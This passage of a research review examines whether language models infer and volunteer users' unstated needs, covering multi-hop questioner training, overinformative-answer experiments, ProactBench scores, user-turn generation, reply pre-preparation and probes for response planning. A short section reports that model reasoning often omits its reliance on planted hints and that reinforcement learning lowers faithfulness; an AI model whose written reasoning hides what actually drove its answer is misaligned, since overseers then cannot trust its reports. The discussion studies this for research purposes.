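Imitation helped here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The target questions relied only on information the questioner would have. Still, pairs of questions added much more than imitation did on MuSiQue. On StrategyQA, the other development benchmark, imitation alone produced 8.0 points of the 8.4-point gain. A likely reason is that MuSiQue's chains are longer, so the right next question is less often obvious.

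Imitation was also poor at teaching persistence. The method dropped an example when none of the sampled questions was good enough, which happened in 24,538 unfinished searches. A model trained only on good demonstrations doesn't learn what to do when no good move is available.

Two further tests address planning more directly. In one, Levy and colleagues hid the evidence from the trained questioner while it searched. On MuSiQue, coverage fell by 8.4 points in one training run and 8.7 in the other. If the questioner had only learned a standard list of queries for each type of task, hiding the evidence should not have lowered coverage. In the other test, the questioner had to plan its questions from the request alone, and coverage fell by 4.3 and 6.4 points.

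The first result counts against a fixed routine, and the second counts against a complete plan made at the start, since such a plan would have survived. Both fit a questioner that reads what it has found and infers what is missing at that point, much as a model can infer damp from the word "bathroom". But the questioner might also plan a step or two ahead and revise the plan as evidence comes in, and these tests can't distinguish that from making a fresh inference each time. It also hadn't been trained under either restriction, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar set-up. Neither restriction made a detectable difference on StrategyQA, where the restricted versions asked little more than one question.

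An agent that appears to follow a chain may be taking a shortcut. On the question about *Gracie*, both trained versions found the film set in St. Louis by searching for a title beginning "Meet Me in", before identifying the director or his birthplace. The prompted model found the birthplace, searched for it four more times, and then stopped searching. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could often find later evidence without the earlier steps, because each MuSiQue task has only 20 paragraphs to search. Their measure of depth therefore shows how far along the benchmark's chain a piece of evidence lies, but the agent may not have reasoned that far to find it.

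The questioner's skill carried over to a new setting. Levy and colleagues placed the questioner, without further training, in a customer-service agent with a simulated customer. On 25 retail tasks, it succeeded 34% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 32% with another, compared with 13% and 12% for the untrained version, and it asked fewer questions. A general habit, such as using the details already available to look up the next record, could explain this, but a stored association between MuSiQue topics and search queries could not.

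Proactive helpfulness requires an assistant to tell the user about a need as well as find it. On MuSiQue, the accuracy of the final answers rose from 41.1 to 43.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A chat assistant with the same training might look up how damp affects drying paint and then reply "About four hours" without mentioning the damp.

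## Tests of what assistants volunteer and whether they foresee the user's reply

Researchers can test a finished assistant without knowing how its developer trained it. They change a detail in the conversation, such as a bathroom to a bedroom, and see whether what the assistant volunteers changes too. This can rule out a fixed phrase and many learned associations as explanations, but it can't show whether the assistant planned ahead or only inferred what the user needed.

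### The same question with a different goal

Psychologists ran this kind of test on people long before chat models existed. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes a 1979 experiment in which Herbert Clark studied how liquor-store employees answered when asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than five dollars. Employees were more likely to give the actual price if the person had said they wanted to buy some bourbon. They were more likely to answer with a plain yes or no if the person had said they had five dollars to spend, since that person only needs to know whether they can afford the bottle.

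Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, gave written versions of such situations to people and language models. In their first experiment, the reader works in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" would answer the question, but people most often said no and offered only the iced coffee. They hardly ever suggested just the wine.

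A model could give the same answer by picking the item most like iced tea, without considering what the customer wants. The second experiment therefore kept the question and the available items the same but changed the asker's purpose. In a case of this kind, a friend might ask whether you have a dust sheet when you have only an old curtain and a roll of bubble wrap. A helpful reply would mention the curtain if the friend is painting a ceiling, but the bubble wrap if the friend is moving a mirror.

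The researchers wrote 12 such pairs of situations, and 119 people supplied usable answers. People's suggestions changed with the purpose. GPT-3, the main model in the study, did much worse until the prompt included a worked example. The table gives the share of answers of each kind, leaving out some smaller categories:

| Who answered | Only the best item for the purpose | A less suitable item, or a mix of related ones | Every item | No item |
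|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 31% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of the reasoning only | 28% | 21% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of an answer only | 54% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of both | 45% | 22% | 9% | 0% |

When the prompt included an example answer, GPT-3 named the best item alone more often than people did. Including the reasoning without an answer helped much less. The example also had to be about purposes. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used the prompts from the café experiment instead, GPT-3 went back to listing everything or offering the item most similar to the one requested.

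The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could adjust to the asker's purpose once an example had shown it what sort of relevance mattered, but the order of the items may explain some of its success. To give the models the best chance, the researchers always put the best item first in the list, so the order changed with the purpose. A model that had learned to offer the first item mentioned would therefore have seemed sensitive to the purpose. GPT-3 can't have followed that rule consistently, since it named the best item alone only about half the time. GPT-3 and the early version of ChatGPT in the study are also long out of date, so the study's design is now more interesting than its scores.

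### Why a model might list everything

Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, developed a mathematical model of how people choose what to add to a yes-or-no answer. It resembles Allen's railway clerk, with probabilities in place of rules of thumb. The answerer first works out what decision $D$ the asker is probably facing, given the question $q$:

$$P(D \mid q) \propto Q(q \mid D)\,P(D).$$

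Here $P(D)$ is how likely that decision was beforehand, and $Q(q \mid D)$ is how likely somebody facing it would be to ask this question. A customer who wanted iced coffee would probably have asked for iced coffee, so a question about iced tea is good evidence that the customer wants iced tea. The answerer then gives each possible reply $r$ a score:

$$U(r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_D[V(D,r)] - w_c\,C(r) + (1-\beta)\log L_0(w \mid r).$$

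$V(D,r)$ is how good a choice the customer can make after hearing the reply, and the expectation averages it over the decisions the customer might be facing. $C(r)$ is the effort of giving the reply, which $w_c$ converts into the same units. The last term rewards replies that tell the customer more about $w$, what the café has in stock. For the café question, $\beta$ was 0.96 in the best fit to people's answers, so the last term hardly matters.

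Linglib, a code library of formal models from linguistics, includes a simplified version with numbers. It assumes a five-in-eight chance that the customer wants iced tea and a one-in-eight chance for each of the other drinks. It also sets $w_c$ at 0.96 and counts one unit of effort for each drink the answerer names. The scores then come out as follows:

| Reply after "no" | Usefulness to the customer | Effort | Score | Score if effort cost nothing |
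|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Iced coffee | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 | 5.28 |
| Soda | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.01 |
| Chardonnay | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 | 3.13 |
| All three | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 | 6.85 |

Naming all three drinks is the most useful reply because it covers customers who turn out to want something unexpected. Suggesting the iced coffee ranks higher only because it takes less effort. Without that difference, the full list would rank well above it.

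GPT-3's full lists are weak evidence that it hadn't worked out what the asker wanted. People in the experiments had to type every word, with copying and pasting disabled, while nothing discourages a model from adding text unless its training penalised length. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. A model that lists everything may have inferred the need and added the other items anyway, or it may have inferred nothing, and the list would look the same. Volunteered content can show whether a model inferred the need only if the test penalises irrelevant additions.

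An answerer who followed these formulas would look ahead only to the customer's next choice. The calculation doesn't involve the answerer's own later words, so it describes an inferred need rather than latent planning.

### Needs that build up over a conversation

The café question presents a single need in a few lines, while *ProactBench* (May 2026) spreads the relevant details over a conversation of up to ten turns. Harfi and colleagues generate each conversation with three models. The *Planner* is given the simulated user's background and hidden goal, and selects which facts the user will reveal and when. The *User Agent* writes these into ordinary messages in a particular style, such as terse and exact or chatty and emotional. The *Assistant Model* receives only the messages, so it isn't told that the conversation is a test.

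At certain turns the Planner declares a *trigger*, which means the next answer will be scored. It writes the scoring criteria before the assistant answers, so it cannot adjust them to fit the answer, and it uses only facts the user has already revealed. A separate judge model then reads the conversation and the criteria and grades the answer as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

Triggers come in three types. An *emergent* trigger comes early and requires an inference from one detail. In one conversation, a user asks what belongs in a design review package and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. A good answer warns that the schedule may slip. A *critical* trigger comes later and requires the assistant to combine several details. A *recovery* trigger comes after the user says the task is finished. The assistant passes if it uses a specific detail from earlier to add something useful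 about what comes next.

In one of the critical triggers, a user is planning food for a two-night road trip. The user has said that the motel room has only a mini-fridge and that a stop to photograph the sunrise will delay breakfast until mid-morning. In the next message, the user mentions ripe tomatoes at home that need eating soon, wilted lettuce, and hating to waste food. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, pointed out that the user would be away for at least three days and that delicate produce wouldn't last that long. It passed because it connected the vegetables to the trip. An answer that dealt with the tomatoes but ignored the trip would have received partial credit.

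The model couldn't have passed by using a fixed phrase, but it might have passed by using a learned association. People who write about packing for a trip often mention using up fresh food first, and the model may have seen many such posts. One could check this by keeping the tomatoes and replacing the trip with a weekend at home, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did when they varied the asker's purpose. *ProactBench* has no matched pairs of this kind, so a high score shows that a model often says something suited to the details, but not that its suggestion would have changed if the details had been different.

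The varied communication styles come fairly close to the rewording test, in which the need stays the same and the wording changes. Harfi and colleagues compared how each model's pass rate fell as the styles became harder for models in general. On recovery triggers, GPT-5.5 kept its advantage across easy and hard styles, while Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and two other strong models did best with the easier ones. Dependence on familiar wording could produce that difference. But terse users also reveal less in each message, so the models have less information to work with as well as different wording.

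### When the user says the task is finished

The published test contains 198 conversations with 624 triggers, and Harfi and colleagues ran it on 16 models in April 2026. Developers have released newer models since then, so the scores are a record of that spring. The table gives pass rates for some of the models:

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
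| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 51.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 models did worst on recovery triggers, and 14 passed fewer than a fifth of them. The differences between models are less certain than they appear, because the margins of error are calculated as if the triggers were independent. All 198 conversations come from 25 scenarios, each written in up to ten styles.

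Forgetting does not seem to explain the low recovery scores. For 15 of the 16 models, the pass rate showed no clear decline when the relevant detail was further back in the conversation. General ability doesn't explain them well either. Across the 16 models, scores on six standard tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and following instructions correlated strongly with each other (0.83 on average). Emergent and critical scores correlated about as strongly with those tests (0.80 and 0.86), but the correlation for recovery scores averaged only 0.51. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one of the coding tests but passed a fifth as many recovery triggers.

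With only 16 models, plausible values for that 0.51 range from 0.29 to 0.71. Three of the six separate correlations with recovery were statistically significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and none were afterwards. Capable models may well have some advantage on recovery triggers, but the sample is too small to establish it.

Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 failed recovery answers from eight models. In 44%, the model gave a generic closing, such as praise for the plan and a wish for good luck. In another 45%, it repeated or summarised finished work. Curt acknowledgements made up 6%, and suggestions unconnected to the conversation only 4%. The mix varied widely between models. Generic closings made up 70% of GPT-4o's failures but 20% of GPT-5.5's, which were mostly repetition.

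In the hatchback conversation described at the start, GPT-5.5 passed by giving a checklist that included the projector, its power cable, gaffer tape and a backup copy of the file. Qwen3.5-397B praised the user's plan, noted that the tripod would fit in the hatchback, invited the user to get in touch if anything changed, and ended by wishing them luck.

This kind of closing looks like a fixed phrase, or at least a habit that the user's sign-off triggers. But the remark about the tripod shows that the model was still using details from the conversation, though not to predict what the user would need next. Telling models that the task is over seems to stop them from anticipating the user's needs, and different developers' training could easily have strengthened that habit to different degrees. Harfi and colleagues also suspect the training data, but they did not test this.

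The set-up cannot show whether a model plans ahead by raising a topic before the trigger. To compare models fairly, the researchers generated every conversation once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, and each of the 16 models then rewrote only the answers at the triggers. A model that would have mentioned the packing list several turns earlier, to prepare the user for the next day, had no chance to do so.

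### How much depends on the judge

GPT-5.4 served as the Planner, the User Agent and the judge, and the best model on recovery, GPT-5.5, comes from the same developer. A judge may favour answers in a style close to its own. Harfi and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 judge the answers of seven models in 50 of the conversations. The scores below count a partial pass as half:

| Judge | GPT-5.5's recovery score | Lead over the next model |
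|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9% | 25.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7% | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 5.0 points |

GPT-5.5 stayed in front, but most of its lead disappeared. Across all three trigger types, Qwen3.5-397B came first under both of the other judges. The new judges still applied criteria that GPT-5.4 had written, so changing the judge would not reveal whether GPT-5.4 tends to write criteria that suit the kind of help GPT-5.5 gives.

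Human raters agreed fairly well with the original judge, GPT-5.4. Of the 45 answers that at least three people had rated, the majority gave the same mark as GPT-5.4 on 29 and differed by one step on another 13. The judge is probably good enough to identify large differences between models, but a gap of a few points means little.

### Telling the model what to supply

Harfi and colleagues argue that models fail recovery triggers out of habit rather than inability. Their main evidence is an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed only about a tenth of these triggers. They gave it the same conversations again, with the scoring criteria for each answer added to its instructions. Eight raters then compared the new answers with the originals, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the new answer in 80% of 144 comparisons. Even when the original had passed, they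 preferred the new answer in 70% of comparisons.

The model's weights and the conversation were unchanged, and Harfi and colleagues say that the criteria contained no new facts. It therefore seems that Gemini was able to write a better closing than the one it gave unprompted. This fits the result with GPT-3, which chose suitable items far more often after one example.

It doesn't follow that Gemini could have found the need by itself. In the hatchback conversation, the criteria were based on the idea that loading the car calls for a packing list. These criteria supply both the relevant detail and the kind of help to offer, so the model only has to write the list. The equivalent in the railway example would be a supervisor whispering "He doesn't know the gate" to the clerk, whose answer would improve because the supervisor had made the inference.

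Gemini could also infer from the criteria that its answer would be marked, which might have improved the answer in general. A fairer test would use one instruction for every conversation, such as "Before you finish, mention one thing this user will need next." If that produced most of the improvement, the model could identify the need but usually didn't mention it unprompted. If only the specific criteria helped, the model had trouble identifying the need. Another useful test would supply the criteria from a different conversation, so that the model could still infer that it was being marked but would get no hint about what to include.

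The study is also weaker evidence that users want such additions. The button for each answer described it as "more helpful and proactive", so a rater who found the extra advice tiresome might still have chosen the answer that contained it. Raters were also reading about somebody else's trip or event, after that person had said the task was finished. The rater who disagreed most with the others chose the guided answer only 20% of the time and spent a median of 20 seconds on each comparison. Without that rater, the overall preference for the guided answer rises to about 90%.

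### Letting the model write the user's next message

*ProactBench* measures what the assistant volunteers, but not whether it had any expectation of how the user would respond. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) approaches that question through user-turn generation, in which the model writes the user's next message. A chat model reads a conversation in a fixed format, the *chat template*, with markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Normally the software stops the model at the end of its answer. The researchers instead added the marker that opens a user message and let the model continue.

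The result counts as a genuine follow-up if it reacts to something specific in the conversation, for example by asking about a step in the assistant's reasoning. Another language model made this judgement, and it agreed with human annotators on about 90% of the examples checked. The tests covered 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and GLM families. Most of the prompts were school mathematics problems, difficult science questions, or writing tasks with precise instructions.

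The researchers first ran the models at *temperature* 0, a setting at which a model always writes the token it considers most likely. Genuine follow-ups were very rare, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Higher temperatures make the choice more random, and there the rates rose:

| Model | Correct mathematics answers | Follow-ups to mathematics, temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Follow-ups to writing tasks, temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
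|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the ability to anticipate the user as latent, since it appears only with sampling. The rates at temperature 0 may understate this ability, however, because an answer can have many sensible follow-ups but there is only one exact copy of the original question. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to copying the question and 70% to sensible follow-ups, split evenly among 14 different openings at 5% each. At temperature 0 it will copy the question every time, even though the follow-ups together are more than twice as likely.

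At temperature 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, so the follow-up rate estimates how much probability it gives to follow-ups. For Qwen3.5-27B on mathematics, this rate was 22%. Most of the remaining text was not a reasonable guess at some other reply. In the temperature 0 runs, Qwen models repeated the user's earlier message in 78.5% of cases and wrote a new task in only 1.4%. Predicting a new task would have deserved some credit, since people who get a correct answer to an arithmetic problem may well move on to another.

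Models from the other families failed differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss models restated the assistant's answer 70% of the time. GLM-4.7 often produced the kind of planning notes it would write before answering, beginning "Here's a thinking process". These models seem to have continued writing as the assistant after the marker for the user's turn.

### Cutting the answer short or adding a question

If the models were not using the assistant's answer, changing it should make no difference. Shekkizhar and colleagues either cut off at least the last quarter of the answer or added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end.

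Truncating answers to math problems raised the rate of genuine follow-ups from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for the larger gpt-oss model. In one case, GLM-4.7's calculation was cut off at the word "Price", and the model, writing as the user, replied, "Complete your answer." Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero. Adding a question to the writing tasks raised the larger gpt-oss model's rate from 1.3% to 25.7%, but GLM-4.7's rate barely changed. Qwen3.5-27B wrote the same text as before in almost 94% of cases.

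Some models therefore use the answer when they write the user's message, at least when the answer almost requires a response. Noticing that a calculation has stopped partway takes much less foresight than predicting that a person who has just painted a bathroom will want a shower. In a more impressive example, GLM-4.7 wrote a poem, and the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end of its answer. Writing as the user, the model replied that the poem was great but that the request had been for at least 350 words. This reply identified a real shortcoming in the answer, but only after the answer was finished.

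The results for the gpt-oss models need more caution. In one example that the judge accepted as a genuine follow-up to a chemistry question, the supposed user message opens with the marker for the model's private reasoning and then works out whether a molecule is chiral. Here the model is continuing an unfinished solution rather than predicting what a person would type. Truncated answers may produce more text of this kind because they give a model more to continue. The choice of judge also mattered. When the researchers replaced a smaller judge model with the final one, the larger gpt-oss model's rate on one set of real conversations fell from 43% to 16%.

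### Training that was not about user messages

Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B with the method of CollabLLM, which rewards answers for how the conversation goes afterwards. They expanded 200 hard mathematics problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples. They trained one version to reproduce the assistant's side of these conversations and another with reinforcement learning. Neither version was trained to write the user's side.

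| Version of Qwen3.5-2B | Correct mathematics answers | Follow-ups to writing tasks | Follow-ups to science questions | Follow-ups in health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning made genuine follow-ups far more common but reduced the model's correct mathematics answers by more than a third. Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect on follow-ups but did not cause that drop.

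Fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt that learning to answer with the future of a conversation in mind also makes a model better at predicting it. Fine-tuning produced by far the larger gain, and it did so by imitation, with no reward during training for anticipating the user's reply. The training examples did, however, contain several turns, so they repeatedly exposed the model to user messages that responded to an earlier answer. This may have been enough to weaken its habit of starting again with the original question. The large drop in accuracy also suggests that the training changed the model quite broadly. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't measure whether either version volunteered more useful context in its answers, the result that would matter most for proactive helpfulness.

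### Whether a poor user message means poor foresight

Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the assistant's answers, so a model can process thousands of user messages without learning to write them. Many training examples also contain only one question and answer, so the marker for a user message nearly always precedes a new question. A model could therefore foresee the user's reaction while it answers and still produce nonsense after that marker.

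Shekkizhar and colleagues reply that the Qwen3.5 models share a template, yet their follow-up rates at temperature 0 ranged from 0% to about 13%, so the template can't be the whole explanation. That is true, but models of different sizes could respond differently to the same template, or have been trained somewhat differently. The researchers had no access to the training data for any of the models they tested. They largely accept the point about single-turn training, and say that a lack of multi-turn data is the sort of gap their test should expose.

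The health conversations in the table support the objection. They were real exchanges of several turns, from which the researchers had removed the last user message. The original Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups in 36.7% of them, compared with only 1% or 2% on writing tasks and science questions. The model could evidently write a plausible user message when the conversation looked likely to continue. Its near-zero scores elsewhere reflect what usually follows a test question more than a general lack of foresight.

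Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, were also tested in *ProactBench*, which allows a rough comparison. At temperature 0.7, both passed about 73% of its emergent triggers, while their rates of genuine follow-ups to writing tasks were 10% and 30%, respectively. The smaller model was just as good at inferring an unstated need early in a conversation, even though it was much less likely to write a convincing user reply. However, the conversations in the two tests were very different, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

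A model can also fail in the opposite way, by making an accurate prediction and never using it. In SimpleToM, an earlier test that Shekkizhar and colleagues mention, leading models correctly identified what a character knew in more than 95% of cases but correctly predicted what the character would do in fewer than half.

A more direct experiment would combine the methods. A researcher could give the model the question about bathroom paint with the bare answer "About four hours", have it write many possible user replies, and count how many ask about the shower. The same model would then answer the question freely, and the researcher would count how often it mentions the shower unprompted. The researcher would repeat both steps after adding to the user's question that there is a second bathroom upstairs. If the model uses its expectations about the user, both counts should fall. If the predicted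 replies stopped mentioning the shower but the answers still did, the remark would look like a habit that doesn't depend on what the model expects the user to ask.

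## Signs of future content in reasoning text and hidden states

If a model chooses its advice before writing that part of the answer, the choice should leave some trace. The trace could be in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or in the hidden states they compute while reading the question. Researchers have found plenty of information about upcoming text in both places, but much of it could be there without any planning.

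### Plans written in the reasoning

Suppose the assistant's reasoning about the bathroom contains the line "They'll want to shower soon, so say when that's safe," and the answer then mentions the shower. This is explicit planning if the answer depends on the line. A researcher could test this by having the model write the answer 100 times with the line in its reasoning and 100 times with the line deleted. If the shower appears in 80 answers with the line and 20 without it, the line was responsible for most of the mentions. If it appears in 80 answers both times, the model would have mentioned the shower anyway.

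Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Some test this by cutting the reasoning short or removing steps to see whether the model needs them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. To test for omissions, researchers commonly add a hint that points to a particular answer, select the cases where it changed the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that the reasoning of models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

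*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects more recent figures. Young evaluated 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Another group found that corrupting individual steps stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. There is also evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stays the same. Since models learn much of their long reasoning from this kind of training, a sensible-looking plan in the text is not good evidence of planning on its own.

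These tests measure effects on the answer to the question asked, not on volunteered content, and those effects could differ. In 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the last 150 to 300 might have no effect on the words "about four hours" but still determine whether the model tells the user about the window, because a note to mention the damp may well come near the end, once the model has settled on a time. The hint results apply more directly to volunteered content. A model that hides its reliance on a hint could also expect the user to want a shower and never write that down, so reasoning without a written plan doesn't show that the model had none.

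Some systems are built so that what they volunteer comes from a written thought. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes an agent that keeps generating thoughts alongside a conversation. After each new event, it retrieves relevant memories, forms thoughts, rates which are worth expressing, and voices the chosen one at a suitable moment. The program around the model enforces this process, so it reveals little about an assistant that answers without such a program.

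### Preparing for replies during a pause

A model is normally idle while the user reads its answer and types a reply. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use that time for what they call *Proactive Thinking*. They ask the model for the two or three most likely replies, and it then writes out its reasoning and next response for each. When the real reply arrives, a small program picks the closest prediction, and the model reuses as much of the prepared text as still fits.

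To decide what fits, the system goes through the prepared text token by token and keeps each token with probability

$$\alpha_i = \min\left(1,\; \ell \cdot \frac{p(\text{token } i \mid \text{actual reply})}{p(\text{token } i \mid \text{predicted reply})}\right).$$

Both probabilities also depend on the conversation and the prepared tokens before this one. The number $\ell$, which the researchers set to 5, controls how lenient the check is. If a token had a probability of 0.6 under the predicted reply but only 0.06 under the actual one, the system keeps it half the time. At the first rejected token, the system discards the rest, and the model continues from there.

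In one simulated consultation, the model played a doctor and asked a patient with forearm pain whether it hurt more to lift the hand with the palm facing down. It predicted that the patient would say yes and prepared a follow-up question about tennis elbow. The prediction was correct, so the model reused all 113 prepared tokens and could respond at once. Earlier in the conversation, it had predicted pain in the shoulder or upper arm, but the patient pointed to the forearm, and the model could reuse only 6 of the 81 tokens it had prepared.

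The researchers tried the method on a guessing game with yes-or-no questions, on medical consultations, and on conversations in which the assistant has to draw out details missing from a vague request. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Task | Predictions included the actual reply | Delay without preparation | Delay with preparation | Accuracy without preparation | Accuracy with preparation |
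|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 97.9% | 2.15 s | 1.03 s | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| Medical consultation | 58.1% | 2.56 s | 1.43 s | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| Vague requests | 35.8% | 3.04 s | 2.32 s | 83.0% | 83.7% |

Another model simulated the users, and the researchers calculated the delays from token counts, assuming 100 tokens per second. The first row is weak evidence of foresight, because a list of two or three predictions can easily cover both yes and no. The drop to 35.8% for vague requests is more informative, since those conversations are closest to ordinary chat.

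The prediction affects how quickly the model responds. When Wang and colleagues deliberately prepared for the wrong reply in the guessing game, the delay rose to 2.56 seconds, longer than with no preparation. But accuracy was 83.0%, so the model didn't need to foresee the reply to respond well. The checking rule should produce this result, since it mostly keeps text that the model was likely to write anyway after reading the real reply.

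The results also support the objection that a poor user message can come from the unfamiliar format rather than poor foresight. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that Qwen models almost never wrote a genuine follow-up when they continued the conversation as the user at temperature 0. Here a newer Qwen model predicted more than half of the patients' replies when a prompt asked for the likeliest ones. However, the tasks differ a great deal, and a doctor's question narrows what the patient can say.

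Proactive Thinking is explicit planning, but the software makes the model do it, and Wang and colleagues say that existing models lack this ability by default. The system also doesn't offer unrequested information, because the prepared text stays hidden until the user replies. An assistant that had prepared for "When can I use the shower?" would still answer the first question with "About four hours" and wait for the user to ask about the shower, instead of including the prepared answer in its first reply.

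### Predicting an answer from the prompt's hidden states

Researchers often use probes to look for plans that a model hasn't written down. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saved the hidden states from which a model produces the first token of its answer. They then let the model finish and labelled the answer with some property, such as its length. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict the label from the hidden states, using 60% of the prompts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

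The probes had to predict six properties of a model's answer. Three were its length, the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem, and which of four kinds of animal would feature in a story. The others were which of five options the model would choose when told to explain its reasoning first, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts. The models were four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the pretrained versions of each.

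The probes did better than chance on all six. For length and number of steps, Dong and colleagues report how well the predictions put the answers in order, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

| Property | Version of the model | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Chat model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
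| Length of the answer | Pretrained only | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Steps in a maths solution | Chat model | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Steps in a maths solution | Pretrained only | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Very small probes were enough, which suggests the information was easy to read and the probes did not have to compute it. The probes also predicted more about the coming answers than the models could state when asked. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response while processing the prompt, which they call *response planning*.

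The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. The models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt led to only one answer. The prompt therefore determined every property of that answer, and would have done so even if the model represented nothing beyond the next token. Many of these properties are also easy to guess from the prompt. A reader can tell that "Explain how vaccines work" will get a longer answer than "Suggest a name for my cat". Similarly, a probe could use a hidden state that represents a question as obscure to predict an error, even though the model had not planned to answer incorrectly.

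The difference between the chat model and its pretrained version has a similar explanation. Later training gives an assistant regular habits, such as writing three paragraphs for an explanation and one line for a fact. These habits make length easier to predict from the type of question, whether or not the model represents the length in advance. The number of steps in a maths solution depends more on the problem, and later training did not make it easier to predict in the Qwen2 results.

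Hanna and Ameisen single out the study by Dong and colleagues for treating a successful probe as proof of planning, and they report evidence against this inference in an appendix. They mainly object that the study never shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. A useful control would be to train the same probe on the hidden states of an unrelated model that had read only the prompts. If this probe predicted the first model's answers almost as well, the original probe had probably learned which questions get which answers.

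The multiple-choice result may be the hardest to dismiss, because the models wrote an explanation before they chose. If the choice is already present before the explanation, the explanation may only justify it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Esakkiraja and colleagues that similarly found that models decide on answers before they generate reasoning. But if a question is easy, a probe could find the obvious answer whether or not the model had committed to it.

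The same difficulty would apply to a probe for volunteered context. Researchers could train one to predict, from the hidden states at the end of the question, whether the answer will advise opening a window. The probe might well succeed by detecting that the room is damp. It would then have picked up an inferred need, or only the word "bathroom", and not necessarily a plan to give the advice.

### Computing ahead and leaving breadcrumbs

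Even when a model uses information later, it may not have computed it for that purpose. Wu et al. (2024), a different group from the one behind CollabLLM, introduced the term pre-caching and contrast it with *breadcrumbs*. In pre-caching, the model does extra work at an early token to help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later.

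Both pre-caching and breadcrumbs could occur in the answer about paint. While writing "About four hours", the network might pre-cache by working out when the shower will be usable, which doesn't help it predict "four" or "hours". After "About four hours in a", a representation of the room as damp helps it predict "dry room". If the model later uses that representation for the advice about the window, the representation is a breadcrumb. A probe trained to predict the advice would succeed in both cases.

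Wu and colleagues used *myopic* training to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In this method, the loss on later tokens can't adjust what the network computes at earlier ones, so training doesn't reward pre-caching. If a model trained this way predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the performance. A gap between the two models would point to pre-caching.

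Neither is enough for latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because even a pre-cached result has no effect on the words in between if the model doesn't use it until the later sentence begins.

### Recovering the next paragraph

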